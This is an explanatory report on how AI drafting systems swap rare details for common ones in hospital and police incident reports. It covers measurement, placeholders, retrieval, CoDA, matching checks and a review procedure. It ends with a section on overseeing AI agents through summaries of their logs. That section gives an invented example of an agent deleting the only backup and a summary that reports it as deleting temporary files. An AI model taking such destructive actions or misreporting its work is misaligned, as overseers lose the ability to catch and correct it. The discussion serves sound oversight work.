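Suppose 1% of details are swaps, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. It correctly flags 0.95% of all details and wrongly flags 1.98%, for a total of 2.93%, nearly three times the true rate. The formula corrects 2.93% to 1%. But if the hospital had estimated the specificity at 97.5%, the formula would give less than 0.5%. When swaps are this rare, it is safer for a person to check every flag, about 29 for every 1,000 details. A person should also check a random sample of the details the judge passed, because a judge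 that shares the system's bias will miss the swaps that matter most.

Good results on planted errors can also be misleading. The narrow judges in the study by Gupta and colleagues typically found 95% of planted errors. But the judges for misplaced text found only 13% of the cases clinicians had labeled, and only 24% of their flags matched a clinician's label. The clinicians often meant something subtler than a single moved sentence. A swapped drug name is easier to define than misplaced text, but real notes are messier than test notes, so the hospital should also compare a sample of real reports with their sources.

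### Real and invented names

Invented names are convenient for testing because they reveal nothing about real patients and the model can't have memorised facts about them. But models may not handle them the way they handle real rare names. *CxMP* (2026), a grammar test that used both real and artificial names, warns that artificial ones can lower performance, particularly in smaller models.

Invented names could make the measured swap rate too high or too low. A made-up drug called "omeprizole" looks like a misspelling, so a system might reasonably correct it to "omeprazole", and the test would overstate the swap rate for real drugs. A system might also copy a random string such as "xkpmewqi" perfectly, which would make the rate look too low. The main test should therefore use real drugs from the hospital's formulary and real first names and surnames in new combinations. Any invented names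 should have a separate result.

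## Drafting so that rare details survive

Once a hospital has measured its system's swap rate, the most direct way to lower it is to keep the model from writing critical values at all, because a model that never writes the drug's name can't replace it with a more common one.

### Inserting critical values by program

This takes three steps:

1. Software extracts each critical value and records its position in the source. A program checks that the text at that position matches the value exactly.
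2. The model drafts the report with a labelled placeholder for each value, for example "Pump {failed pump} stopped while giving {drug in failed pump}."
3. A program replaces the placeholders with the extracted values.

The exact match in step 1 prevents the extractor from changing "fomepizole" to "omeprazole". But if the file mentions both drugs, the extractor could still pick the wrong one, so the hospital needs to test the extraction step separately.

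Inserted words also have to fit the grammar. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a program that adds grammatical endings, such as turning the German surname "Fehling" into "Fehlings" for the genitive. It records the position in the text just before and after it writes each value, so a reviewer could find the value directly. Because the notes are invented, the program starts with the correct values, but with a real record the values still have to be extracted correctly first.

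The idea is older than chatbots. Luong and colleagues (2015) trained a translation system to mark each word outside its vocabulary with the position of the matching word in the source sentence. A later step then looked the word up in a dictionary or copied it unchanged. Other researchers built copying into the model itself. *Neural architectures for resolving references in program code* (2026) explains that CopyNet could either generate a word from a fixed vocabulary or copy one from the input. The pointer-generator network, which See and colleagues introduced for summarisation in 2017, added an explicit probability of generating, p_gen:

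P(word) = p_gen × P(word from vocabulary) + (1 − p_gen) × P(word copied from source)

A copying mechanism makes a rare word available, but the model can still output a common one. Suppose the vocabulary lacks "fomepizole". The generating part of the model gives "omeprazole" a probability of 0.6, while the copying part gives "fomepizole" 0.8 and "omeprazole" 0. The model weights the generating part by p_gen and the copying part by 1 − p_gen. If p_gen is 0.3, fomepizole gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and omeprazole gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If p_gen is 0.8, fomepizole gets 0.16 and omeprazole gets 0.48, so the model writes the wrong drug.

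Some newer methods have the model point to text instead of retyping it. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), an instruction-tuned model gives the start and end of a passage, and software copies the passage. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) compares giving a model a short reference to data with pasting the data into its prompt. In a case study, pasting generally gave lower accuracy.

Another option is to correct the model as it copies. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues built a plugin called CopyGen, which starts once the model has reproduced a run of source text. It proposes a stretch to copy, slightly adjusts the source margin of each token, and accepts the stretch up to the first token that fails. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, CopyGen raised the rate of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%. Further training on the same tasks raised it to 91.3% without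 the plugin. CopyGen needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

### When placeholders go missing

A placeholder system can fail badly if the model omits the placeholders. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, tested one on 600 customer-support cases. Software replaced names, order numbers and products with placeholders, a Llama model wrote two replies to each case, and a program restored the original values.

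Only 1.2% to 3.7% of the extracted values reached the replies, depending on the model. Those values include labels such as urgency, which a reply has no reason to repeat, but the labels can't explain such low figures. None of the 1,200 replies contained a leftover placeholder, but the program deleted any it couldn't fill, so this is little evidence that the facts survived. One setting discouraged the models from repeating words, which may also have discouraged them from copying placeholders out of the prompt.

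The researchers used models with only 1 to 13 billion parameters and were also altering the models' internal activity to control tone, so a current model would probably do better. Even so, a program that assembles incident reports should stop when a required placeholder is missing, and never delete one silently. Shrivastava and colleagues also used a single placeholder for each type of value, so only one product could be restored in a message about two. A report that mentions two pumps or two drugs needs a separate label for each.

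A weaker alternative is to give the model a list of the names in the source. Chellaf, Mdhaffar and colleagues tested this in *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026), with a French summariser that compresses each sentence into one list of numbers and so tends to lose exact names. They extracted the names from each article and supplied them as the opening of the model's output. The share of names in the summaries that did not appear in the article fell from 58.5% to 34.2%.

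Summaries by people scored 34.0% on the same measure, partly because it counts "France" as unsupported when the article has "French Republic". An ordinary version of the model, which read the article word by word, scored 26.9% without any reminder. So the reminder mostly corrected errors that the compression had caused. The model had only 165 million parameters, and the name-finding software missed phone numbers and prices. A hospital's extractor would need its own rules for doses, times and serial numbers.

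Tests by Wen and colleagues in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) suggest that repetitive text can be harder for a model to copy than a rare value. Qwen3.5 with thinking turned off returned nothing for 112 strings, all of them repetitive. A program, rather than the model, should therefore insert a long column of similar pump readings whole.

### Finding documents about rare things

Placeholders only help with values that the file contains. For anything else, such as a pump's recall history, the system can search for documents and draft from them. Thinking before it answers helps a model recall more rare facts, but a document also gives the reviewer something to check the draft against.

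Search can also replace a rare entity with a common one. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021), Chen, Gudipati and colleagues collected groups of entities that share a name and asked search systems about each one. The systems were twice as likely to return the wrong documents for questions about the less popular entity. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) describes how questions about the British rock band Apple returned documents about the company. A model that copies accurately from the wrong document will write a fluent, well-sourced paragraph about the wrong entity.

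Some kinds of search find rare entities better than others. *Dense retrievers* turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, looks for shared words and gives more weight to those that few documents contain. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that a dense retriever called DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to frequency. *RPDR* (2026) suggests this is because a dense retriever given a rare full name mainly matches the common part, such as "John".

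Retrievers newer than DPR have related problems. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, mixed one relevant entity with 799 unrelated ones and counted how often a retriever ranked the relevant one in the top 50. Contriever, a widely used model, did so about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random picking. The queries were related subjects instead of names, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church, so these figures don't show how often a search by name would fail.

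Before running any searches, the researchers could predict which entities a retriever would miss. They added background text to the entries for those entities, which raised a standard ranking score for the top five results by an average of 3.4 points out of 100. A hospital could similarly add each pump's full name, maker and old brand names to its equipment register.

A retriever can also favour passages containing the answer that its underlying language model already prefers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of passages that were identical except for the answer. They measured how strongly the language model behind each retriever preferred one answer without a passage. The stronger the preference, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage with the preferred answer, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52.

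In a harder test, one passage had the expected answer but described the wrong relationship, and the other described the right relationship with a less expected answer. The correlations were still positive, at 0.13 to 0.30. These effects are modest and were measured on single sentences built from templates, but they appeared in all eight retrievers, including two recent ones from the Qwen3 family. If an investigator asks why a pump stopped, a retriever with this bias could rank reports of flat batteries above the one report of a swollen battery.

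It is safer to run a keyword search for the exact name or stock number alongside the dense search, and to keep several results. *Select, Don't Train* (2026) takes this approach with namesakes. The search only has to put the right entity on a shortlist, and a language model then picks from it. For a safety record, a program should also check that the chosen document has the same model number as the device in the file. These steps don't help if the right document isn't in the collection, and a model can still ignore a correct document, as ClashEval found with 2024 models.

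### Allowing blanks

If the search finds nothing, the system needs a way to leave the field empty. A form that accepts only a name or a time forces the model to supply one. Three options are more useful than a single "unknown":

- the source does not mention the value
- the source mentions it, but the words are unclear
- the sources disagree, in which case the field shows both values

A program should enter a value only if the model has supplied a passage that contains it, and otherwise leave a blank. Tests by Ni and colleagues showed that the model's own confidence is a poor guide.

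The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) applies a similar rule even earlier, before the language model runs. It stops if critical information is missing, and warns the user but continues if the gap is minor. The nurse can then fill the gap while the details are fresh, which is better than finding a blank a week later.

The hospital's scoring method also affects whether the system guesses or leaves a field blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading models on accuracy alone encourages them to guess, since a guess may earn a point and a blank never does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. If p is the chance of being right, filling the field raises the expected score only when p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed 90%.

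Blanks take up staff time, and a cautious system may leave out values that the source clearly states. The hospital should test the system on forms with and without the missing value, then count both the invented entries and the needless blanks. Allowing blanks also doesn't prevent a swap when a passage supports the wrong value, as when a bad transcript says "omeprazole".

### Subtracting the usual answer

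A builder who controls the model can also change how it chooses words. CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, gives more weight to a rare word that the model has read but is ignoring. Take the log entry "The pump stopped because its battery had swollen. Action:". The method works like this:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of each possible next word.
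2. Mask one word of the input and run the model again. CoDA tries different words in turn.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities. If masking "swollen" barely changes them, the model is giving that word too little weight. CoDA combines the differences into a score that identifies the overshadowed word.
4. Subtract the logarithm of each next word's probability without "swollen" from the logarithm of its probability with it, then choose the word with the highest result.

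With invented probabilities, the last step looks like this:

| Next word | Full text | "Swollen" masked | Difference in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| replace | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |

Greedy choice would write "recharge". CoDA writes "replace", because "swollen" made that word six times as likely.

The subtraction can also overcorrect. If a third word, "discard", had a probability of 0.07 with the full text and 0.009 with the mask, its difference would be 2.05, the highest of the three. CoDA excludes words with less than 1% of the top word's probability, but "discard" would pass that test.

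The paper reports gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points over greedy choice on three tests. Each figure is the largest gain on its test:

| Test | Model | Greedy choice | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, the researchers' own test | Mistral-7b | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap, completing proverbs with an unusual ending | Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap, following a passage with a changed answer | Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.5% | 26.8% |

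Even with CoDA, Llama-2 got nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong. Without CoDA, asking it to reason step by step, which any user can do, raised its score from 8.5% to 19.2%. Sampling several answers and keeping the most consistent one raised it only to 9.4%, and lowered its scores on some other tests.

The researchers tested CoDA only on these two small, old models, so its effect on current ones is unknown. It also needs at least two runs of the model for each word and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, so it isn't practical for most hospitals.

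### Matching the draft to the source

Software can compare the draft with the source, whatever method produced the draft. The basic checks, described earlier, look for the draft's values in the source and the source's values in the draft. Several refinements make these checks more useful.

The software has to recognise the same value in different formats. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* stores each date, number and identifier in several variants, so that "02:24" could match "2.24 am". Approximate matching is riskier. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system for business documents that accepts similar strings with a lower score. Such a system could accept "omeprazole" as a match for "fomepizole", so it should require exact matches for drug names.

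The same system looks for a value near its label, such as an amount next to "Total:", and gives a lower score to a value that appears in the wrong role. It also checks whether values are consistent with each other, such as whether the items on an invoice add up. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks clinical text into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, such as metoprolol, dosage and 50 mg daily, and compares them as a unit. *VERGE* (2026) first checks whether the quoted words are in the clinical note, then uses a language model to check whether they mean what the draft claims and concern the right person. That model could share the drafting model's bias toward common answers, so fixed rules should check drug names and numbers where possible.

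*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, April 2026) tests a filter that checks individual names and numbers without using the source. The filter rated 985 of them from 500 news summaries, partly by how rare their words are on Wikipedia. On the full set, its detection scores for unsupported items were 0.37 to 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its best score was 0.622, for people, organisations and places, when a name counted as unsupported if none of its main words appeared in the article.

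That best score came from rarity alone, and the filter treated rarer names as more suspicious. This is backwards for frequency swaps, because the filter would tend to flag a correct "fomepizole" and pass a wrong "omeprazole". The filter is extremely fast, but an organisation that has the source should check the draft against it.

### A worked example with 14 critical values

Suppose the nurse types this note, and the patient's file also lists omeprazole as a regular medicine:

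> At 02:17 pump 40718 on Ward 7B stopped while giving fomepizole (1,050 mg in 250 ml). Its battery had swollen and cracked the casing. On Dr Iqbal's advice I moved the patient, who weighs 70 kg, to pump 40781, which restarted the fomepizole at 02:24.

The note has 13 critical values, counting fomepizole twice because it has two roles, and the regular medicine makes 14. The system writes:

> At 02:15 pump 40718 on Ward 7B stopped while giving omeprazole (1,050 mg in 250 ml). Its battery had run down. On Dr Iqbal's advice, the nurse moved the patient, who weighs 70 kg, to pump 40781, which restarted the fomepizole at 2.24 am. The patient regularly takes omeprazole.

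Ten values are right and four are wrong or missing. The table shows what each check finds, assuming the source search covers only names and numbers.

| Error | Search the source for the draft's values | Search the draft for the source's values | Compare values by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:17 became 02:15 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Swollen" became "run down" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The cracked casing is missing | Missed | Caught | Caught |
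| The failed pump's drug became omeprazole | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The wrong drug passes both searches because each name appears somewhere in both texts. Counting mentions might hint at the problem, since the note has "fomepizole" twice and the draft only once, but a good report may also mention a drug less often than its source. The software has to compare the drug that the note places in the failed pump with the drug that the draft places there, which works only if the extraction assigned the roles correctly.

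A check on whether the times make sense would accept 02:15 because it is before the restart at 02:24. The searches would also wrongly flag "2.24 am" unless the software converts times to one format.

If the placeholders had been named by role, the draft would have taken "fomepizole" directly from the note. The model could still have used the placeholder for the regular medicine by mistake, so the role check is worth keeping.

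### Choosing between the options

| Type of failure | Placeholders | Document search | Blanks | CoDA | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript or scan already has the wrong word | No help | Helps if another record has the right one | No help | No help | No help |
| The model misremembers a background fact | No help | Helps if it finds the right entity | Help if the program requires a passage | May help | Flags most additions |
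| The model changes a detail that the source states | Prevent most cases | No help | No help | May help | Catches it unless the substitute is elsewhere in the file |
| A correct value ends up in the wrong role | Help if named by role | No help | No help | Unknown | Needs a role check |
| The model fills a gap | Prevent it if the program requires a source position | May find the value | Help | No help | Catches it unless the value is elsewhere in the file |
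| The draft leaves a detail out | Help if the program requires every placeholder | No help | No help | Unknown | Catches it by searching the draft |
| Main evidence | Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters | Old and recent retrievers, mostly on test questions | Little direct evidence for drafting | Two 7-billion-parameter models | System designs and one rarity filter |

None of these methods reliably repairs a bad transcript, which is why context biasing and a second reading have to come before drafting.

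A hospital that buys a closed commercial model can use everything in the table except CoDA. Matching is the easiest place to start, because it works on the drafts the system already produces and shows which values the model gets wrong. The hospital can then use placeholders for those values and for any others where a single mistake could hurt someone.

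## Reviewing an AI-written incident report

A matching program can compare a draft with a transcript, but it can't detect errors in the transcript or anything important that happened but nobody mentioned. A person has to check for those against the recording and their own memory of the event. Police reports are the best-studied case, with both a randomised trial and a blind comparison of AI-assisted reports.

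### From body camera to signed report

Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, according to Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*. A report goes through five steps:

1. Software transcribes the sound from the officer's camera.
2. The officer enters basic facts, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest.
3. Draft One sends the transcript and these facts to an OpenAI model, together with instructions that Axon wrote.
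4. The model drafts a narrative, which the officer edits and confirms as accurate.
5. A supervisor approves the report or sends it back.

Draft One uses only the audio from an officer's body camera. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted by EFF, pointed out that the recording won't capture anything an officer saw but didn't say.

Errors in these reports can go unnoticed for a long time. Nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so a court may never compare the report with the footage. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 17 risks of using language models in policing in England and Wales. They point out that a detail added to a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or ruin a strong case if the defence shows that the witness never said it.

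### Whether drafting saves time

Fradella and White, professors of criminology and criminal justice, argue that AI drafting doesn't save time and that errors get into reports even when officers review the drafts. The evidence is stronger for the claim about time.

Axon's customers had reported large time savings. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that report-writing time had fallen by 82%. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the criminologist Ian Adams called the number "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

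Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form to when they submitted it. The difference in time between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but the true effect could be anywhere from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. Most of this uncertainty came from a few reports that stayed open for a very long time. A second analysis, which used the logarithm of the time and so gave those reports less weight, estimated a saving of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% saving to a 20% loss. The trial therefore rules out a saving close to 82%, but is compatible with one of 10%.

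The measured time also included more than writing the narrative. Officers have to enter every witness, suspect and piece of property separately, which Draft One doesn't do for them. Matthew Barter, a Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, told Proof News that officers probably also spent time checking and correcting the drafts.

Officers' impressions were different. Boehme, Adams and colleagues went back to the officers in the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), and about half said the tool had saved them time. Adams gives that figure in an RTI International podcast interview, *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), and adds that the department decided not to buy the product. A department that runs its own trial should time the reports as well as ask officers how long they took.

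*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement, and report writing* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied ADA, an early tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. Officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video call, and ADA turned the audio into a witness statement. Most users thought it had sped up their work, but the force's records showed an average of 18.5 extra minutes per incident.

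The added time was above that average when the incident led to an investigation. In those cases, the call took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. For other incidents, the call took 2 minutes longer and the paperwork 12 minutes longer. Officers were still testing the software and the sample was small, so these numbers may not apply to later versions.

Clinical notes are the only area with some evidence that AI saves time. In a summary published by the American Civil Liberties Union, Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which AI scribes saved about 13 minutes, or less than 3%, of every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The clinicians had chosen to take part, and their work outside normal hours didn't decrease.

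### Whether the finished reports are accurate

Axon compared 80 Draft One narratives with 200 that officers wrote alone. The AI narratives scored better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. However, the two sets came from different incidents, and a narrative can score well on all five measures and still name the wrong witness.

In a later independent test, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them AI-assisted, to 92 experienced police supervisors. The supervisors weren't told which reports were AI-assisted and couldn't identify them. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

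This is the best support for the claim that errors survive review, since officers had presumably already edited the reports, but the evidence is modest. If AI made no difference, a gap in accuracy ratings at least this large would occur 3.8% of the time, and accuracy was only one of several qualities the supervisors rated. The researchers also point out that all six of their estimates went against the AI reports, which would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time if the estimates were independent. They probably aren't, because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The ratings are also opinions about accuracy, not counts of errors found in the footage.

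The equal approval rates suggest that a supervisor's signature adds little protection if the supervisor sees only the text.

The Hertfordshire evaluation has the most detailed record of what goes wrong. Its error log includes these additions to witnesses' accounts:

- a woman "of average height and brown hair", when the witness hadn't described her
- a threat made at "around 18:00", when the witness hadn't given a time
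- clear weather and an unobstructed view, when the witness had mentioned neither

These look like the stock values that models use to fill gaps. The last, a clear view, is the most dangerous because it makes an identification more convincing. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird say such inventions became easier to prevent as the trial went on, but omissions remained common.

The evaluation also includes parts of two statements from the same interview, one written by the AI system ADA and the other by an officer. The officer wrote "Sunday 18th February 2024" where ADA wrote "a Sunday morning", which is too broad. The officer also wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during a call to the emergency services, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. The evaluation doesn't establish which account is right, so this difference can't count as an error by either.

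Newer systems that also use the video make mistakes too. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested several on 27 British body-camera recordings. Of the events described by the best system overall, 13.6% had no support in the footage, and the system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Police don't use this system, and the recordings were mostly of serious incidents published by news outlets, so routine footage might be easier. The speaker errors are still a good reason to check who said something as well as what they said.

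These studies measure time, ratings, unsupported events or errors of all kinds together. None separately counts the cases where a model replaced a rare detail with a common one, so the rate of such errors in real police reports is unknown.

### Absurd errors and plausible ones

In the best-known mistake in an AI police report, software used in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog (Techdirt, *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*, 2026). This error doesn't replace something rare with something common. It is also fairly harmless, since even a reader who knows nothing about the incident will notice it.

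Fradella and White cite an Australian case reported by ABC News. Police were trying out Draft One on an old case involving a hidden firearm, and according to the draft, the suspect had previously threatened a woman's life. An officer who went back to the footage found that the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Readers expect earlier threats in such a case, so nothing in the draft would have looked wrong.

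That might be a frequency swap, in which the model wrote what such reports usually contain, or the speech recogniser may have missed the word "no". A transcript would help settle which, but the published account doesn't include one.

People usually hear about AI errors that somebody noticed, so the well-known examples are mostly absurd. This can mislead reviewers about what to look for. One option in Draft One may make the problem worse. According to Westword, it can insert a nonsensical sentence that the officer has to deal with. This shows whether the officer read the draft, but an officer can pass the test without opening the recording, and the test may teach people that errors look like nonsense. Supervisors could instead use practice cases with plausible errors, kept well away from real reports.

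The main benefit officers describe, that drafts include details they missed or forgot, also makes review harder. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that Draft One had included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. Users interviewed for the US Justice Department's COPS Office also said that drafts included speech they had missed. If the draft had replaced the car's colour with a more common one, the sergeant couldn't have corrected it from memory and would have needed to check the recording.

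### A review procedure

Reviewers often read the draft first and check whatever looks odd. This catches absurd errors, such as the frog. To catch common details that have replaced rare ones, the reviewer needs to know what the recording contains before reading the draft. None of the studies above tested this order, but there is a good argument for it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, warns in the RTI International interview that people grow comfortable with a tool and stop questioning it. Adams says in the same interview that officers remember a report better if they wrote it than if they only reviewed it.

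1. **Save the first draft and the transcript** before anyone edits them.
2. **List the details that could change a decision.** The officer should do this from notes and memory, without opening the draft. The list should cover what started the incident, who did what, names, times, amounts, injuries, weapons and threats, including anything that a witness said did *not* happen.
3. **Find each detail in the recording** and write down where it is. The transcript is useful for finding the place, but the officer should listen to the words, because the recogniser may have made the error.
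4. **Compare the list with the draft in both directions.** If the draft has an important detail that isn't on the list, the officer should find its source or delete it.
5. **Read the whole draft, looking hardest at what seems typical.** For each important sentence, it helps to ask whether it would fit most reports of this kind. If it would, the officer should play that part of the recording again.
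6. **Record every correction,** with the draft's wording, the right wording, the stage where the error began and whether the wrong version is the more common one.

Checking ten details at a minute each takes ten minutes, nearly a fifth of the roughly 55 minutes that the average report in Manchester took before the trial. A department that buys the software to save time will be tempted to skip the check.

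To make the second step easier, Adams suggests that the officer write an outline or dictate an account, have the model turn it into prose, and then edit every sentence. A reviewer can also compare the draft with the outline, which the model didn't write.

The same procedure suits other incidents if the reviewer has the right source. The nurse's pump incident requires the recording and the pump's log, and a software outage requires the server logs. A draft might attribute an outage to a faulty update, a common cause, when the logs show that the servers' clocks had drifted apart. The reviewer should reconstruct the sequence of events from the logs before reading the explanation. If a clinic deletes recordings once a doctor has signed the note, the reviewer has to check the recording before the doctor signs.

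The correction log contains only the errors somebody found. To estimate how many errors were missed, a second person can check some of the same reports without seeing the first person's corrections. Suppose the officer finds 12 errors, the second reviewer finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, which suggests they missed about one. This assumes all errors are equally easy to find, but both people are likely to miss plausible swaps, so the true number is probably higher.

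### A worked example

Here is an invented first draft of 200 words with four errors:

> At 16:42 on 3 March I attended a single-vehicle collision on Mill Lane. A Skoda had left the road and hit a garden wall. The road was dry and visibility was good. The driver, Daniel Reyes, was standing beside the car with burns on both forearms. He said his ears were ringing. I called an ambulance. Mr Reyes said he was driving home from work at about 25 mph. He lost control on the bend and hit the wall, and the driver's airbag inflated. He said he had looked down at his phone just before the collision. He had not drunk any alcohol, and his breath test was negative. A witness, Joan Teale of 14 Mill Lane, was in her front garden. She heard a loud bang, looked up and saw the car hit the wall. She saw no other vehicles. Mr Reyes said the car had been in a collision in January. A local garage had replaced the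 steering wheel and airbag, and he gave me its invoice. A recovery truck took the car to the police compound at 17:35, and an ambulance took Mr Reyes to hospital. I told him that a collision investigator would contact him soon.

The AI-written report reads like an ordinary account of a driver who looked at his phone and crashed. Before opening it, the officer lists seven details that could affect whether Mr Reyes is charged, then checks them against the body-camera recording.

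| Detail | Recording | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Why the car left the road | The airbag went off while he was driving and knocked his hands from the wheel | He lost control, hit the wall, and the airbag inflated |
| Who looked at a phone | The witness, just before the bang | The driver |
| Witness's first name | Jorun, which she spells out | Joan |
| Road conditions | Nobody mentions them, but the video shows a wet road | Dry, with good visibility |
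| Speed | About 25 mph | Same |
| Alcohol | None, negative breath test | Same |
| Earlier repair | New steering wheel and airbag in January | Same |

The first error is a rare event retold as a routine one. Airbags usually inflate because a car has crashed, and they rarely cause the crash. The draft keeps the airbag, the wall and the driver but changes the order of events so that the crash sets off the airbag. "Joan" is the same kind of error, a common name in place of a rarer one. The phone is a real detail attached to the wrong person, and the dry road was made up to fill a gap.

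The errors also make each other more believable. An investigator would normally question why a driver lost control on a dry road, but the phone seems to explain it. The investigator might then recommend a careless driving charge and never examine the airbag, while other customers of the same garage keep driving with the same part.

The only clue in the text is that the witness heard a loud bang and *then* saw the car hit the wall, so the bang can't have been the impact. A very careful reader might notice this, but it would be unwise to rely on that. The burns and ringing ears don't show whether the airbag inflated before the crash or during it, because it can cause both injuries either way.

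A matching program with a correct transcript would flag the missing name "Jorun", but it could easily pass the airbag and the phone.

The officer corrects all four errors. The log entry for the first one might read: "The draft had the airbag inflating after the impact. The driver says at 04:10 in the recording that it inflated first. The transcript is correct, so the error arose in drafting. The draft's version is the more common event." Entries like this from a few hundred reports would give the department a first estimate, probably a low one, of how often its drafts replace a rare detail with a common one.

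The supervisor should receive the finished report along with the list of details and where each one occurs in the recording. Playing two or three of those passages is a better check than rereading the report.

### What labels and saved drafts can reveal

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports, and the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that more states should do the same. Utah requires a notice that the report contains AI-generated text and a statement from the officer that they have checked it for accuracy. California's law, SB 524, also requires a notice, and the department has to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

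EFF reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, directed officers not to use AI for their reports. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

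A defence lawyer can learn from the notice that the model may have replaced a rare detail with a common one, but not where to look. Since every AI-assisted report carries the same notice, readers may soon stop paying attention to it.

The first draft is more useful. When EFF investigated Draft One, it found no record of whether the officer or the AI had caused an error in a report. According to TechBriefly, the software didn't save the original draft after submission, which Axon compared to the way officers write reports by hand. Under California's rule, anyone with access to both versions can see what the officer changed. If the first draft has "Joan" and the final report has "Jorun", the AI made the mistake and the officer caught it. If the two versions are identical, the officer may have found no errors or may not have checked.

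Comparing the first draft with the final report can't reveal a swap that the officer missed, because the wrong detail is in both. In the example, if the officer left the draft unedited, both versions would have the airbag inflating after the impact. Someone would have to play the recording to find the error, though the audit trail identifies which recording to play. The transcript would then show whether the error began in the speech recognition or the drafting. A department that wants to trace swaps should therefore keep the recording and the transcript for as long as it keeps the report.

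Axon's instructions to the model are harder to obtain. In the RTI International interview, Adams objects that companies treat such instructions as intellectual property, which keeps both the public and the officer from reading them, and that California's law doesn't require their disclosure. The instructions could contribute to the errors described here. For example, if they require a sentence on road conditions in every collision report, the model may write one even if nobody mentioned the road.

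## Reviewing summaries used to oversee AI systems

A police officer can check a draft against the recording of the incident. People who oversee AI agents often can't do anything similar. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and its log records each step. Many logs are now too long to read, so overseers rely on summaries written by other models. Here is an invented log entry, followed by its summary:

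> Step 3,112: deleted /backups/customers.db, the only backup of the customer database.

> The agent deleted temporary files to free disk space.

A model summarizing an agent's work may write that the agent deleted temporary files when it deleted the only backup. Agents often delete temporary files and rarely delete an only backup, so the summary replaces a rare event with a common one. An overseer who reads the summary has no reason to open the log.

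### How long the logs are

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a log-reading tool from the UK AI Security Institute and demonstrates it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by sub-agents the main agent had delegated work to. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to get through it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

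Transect uses models to divide a run into phases and label them, then links each label to the log. The labels come from a list written in advance, so an unforeseen event may get the label of a more ordinary one. Transect also labels sub-agents by the main agent's instructions, which may differ from what the sub-agents did. A sub-agent told to tidy the disk might be labeled "housekeeping" even if it deleted the backup.

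### Summaries of what users do

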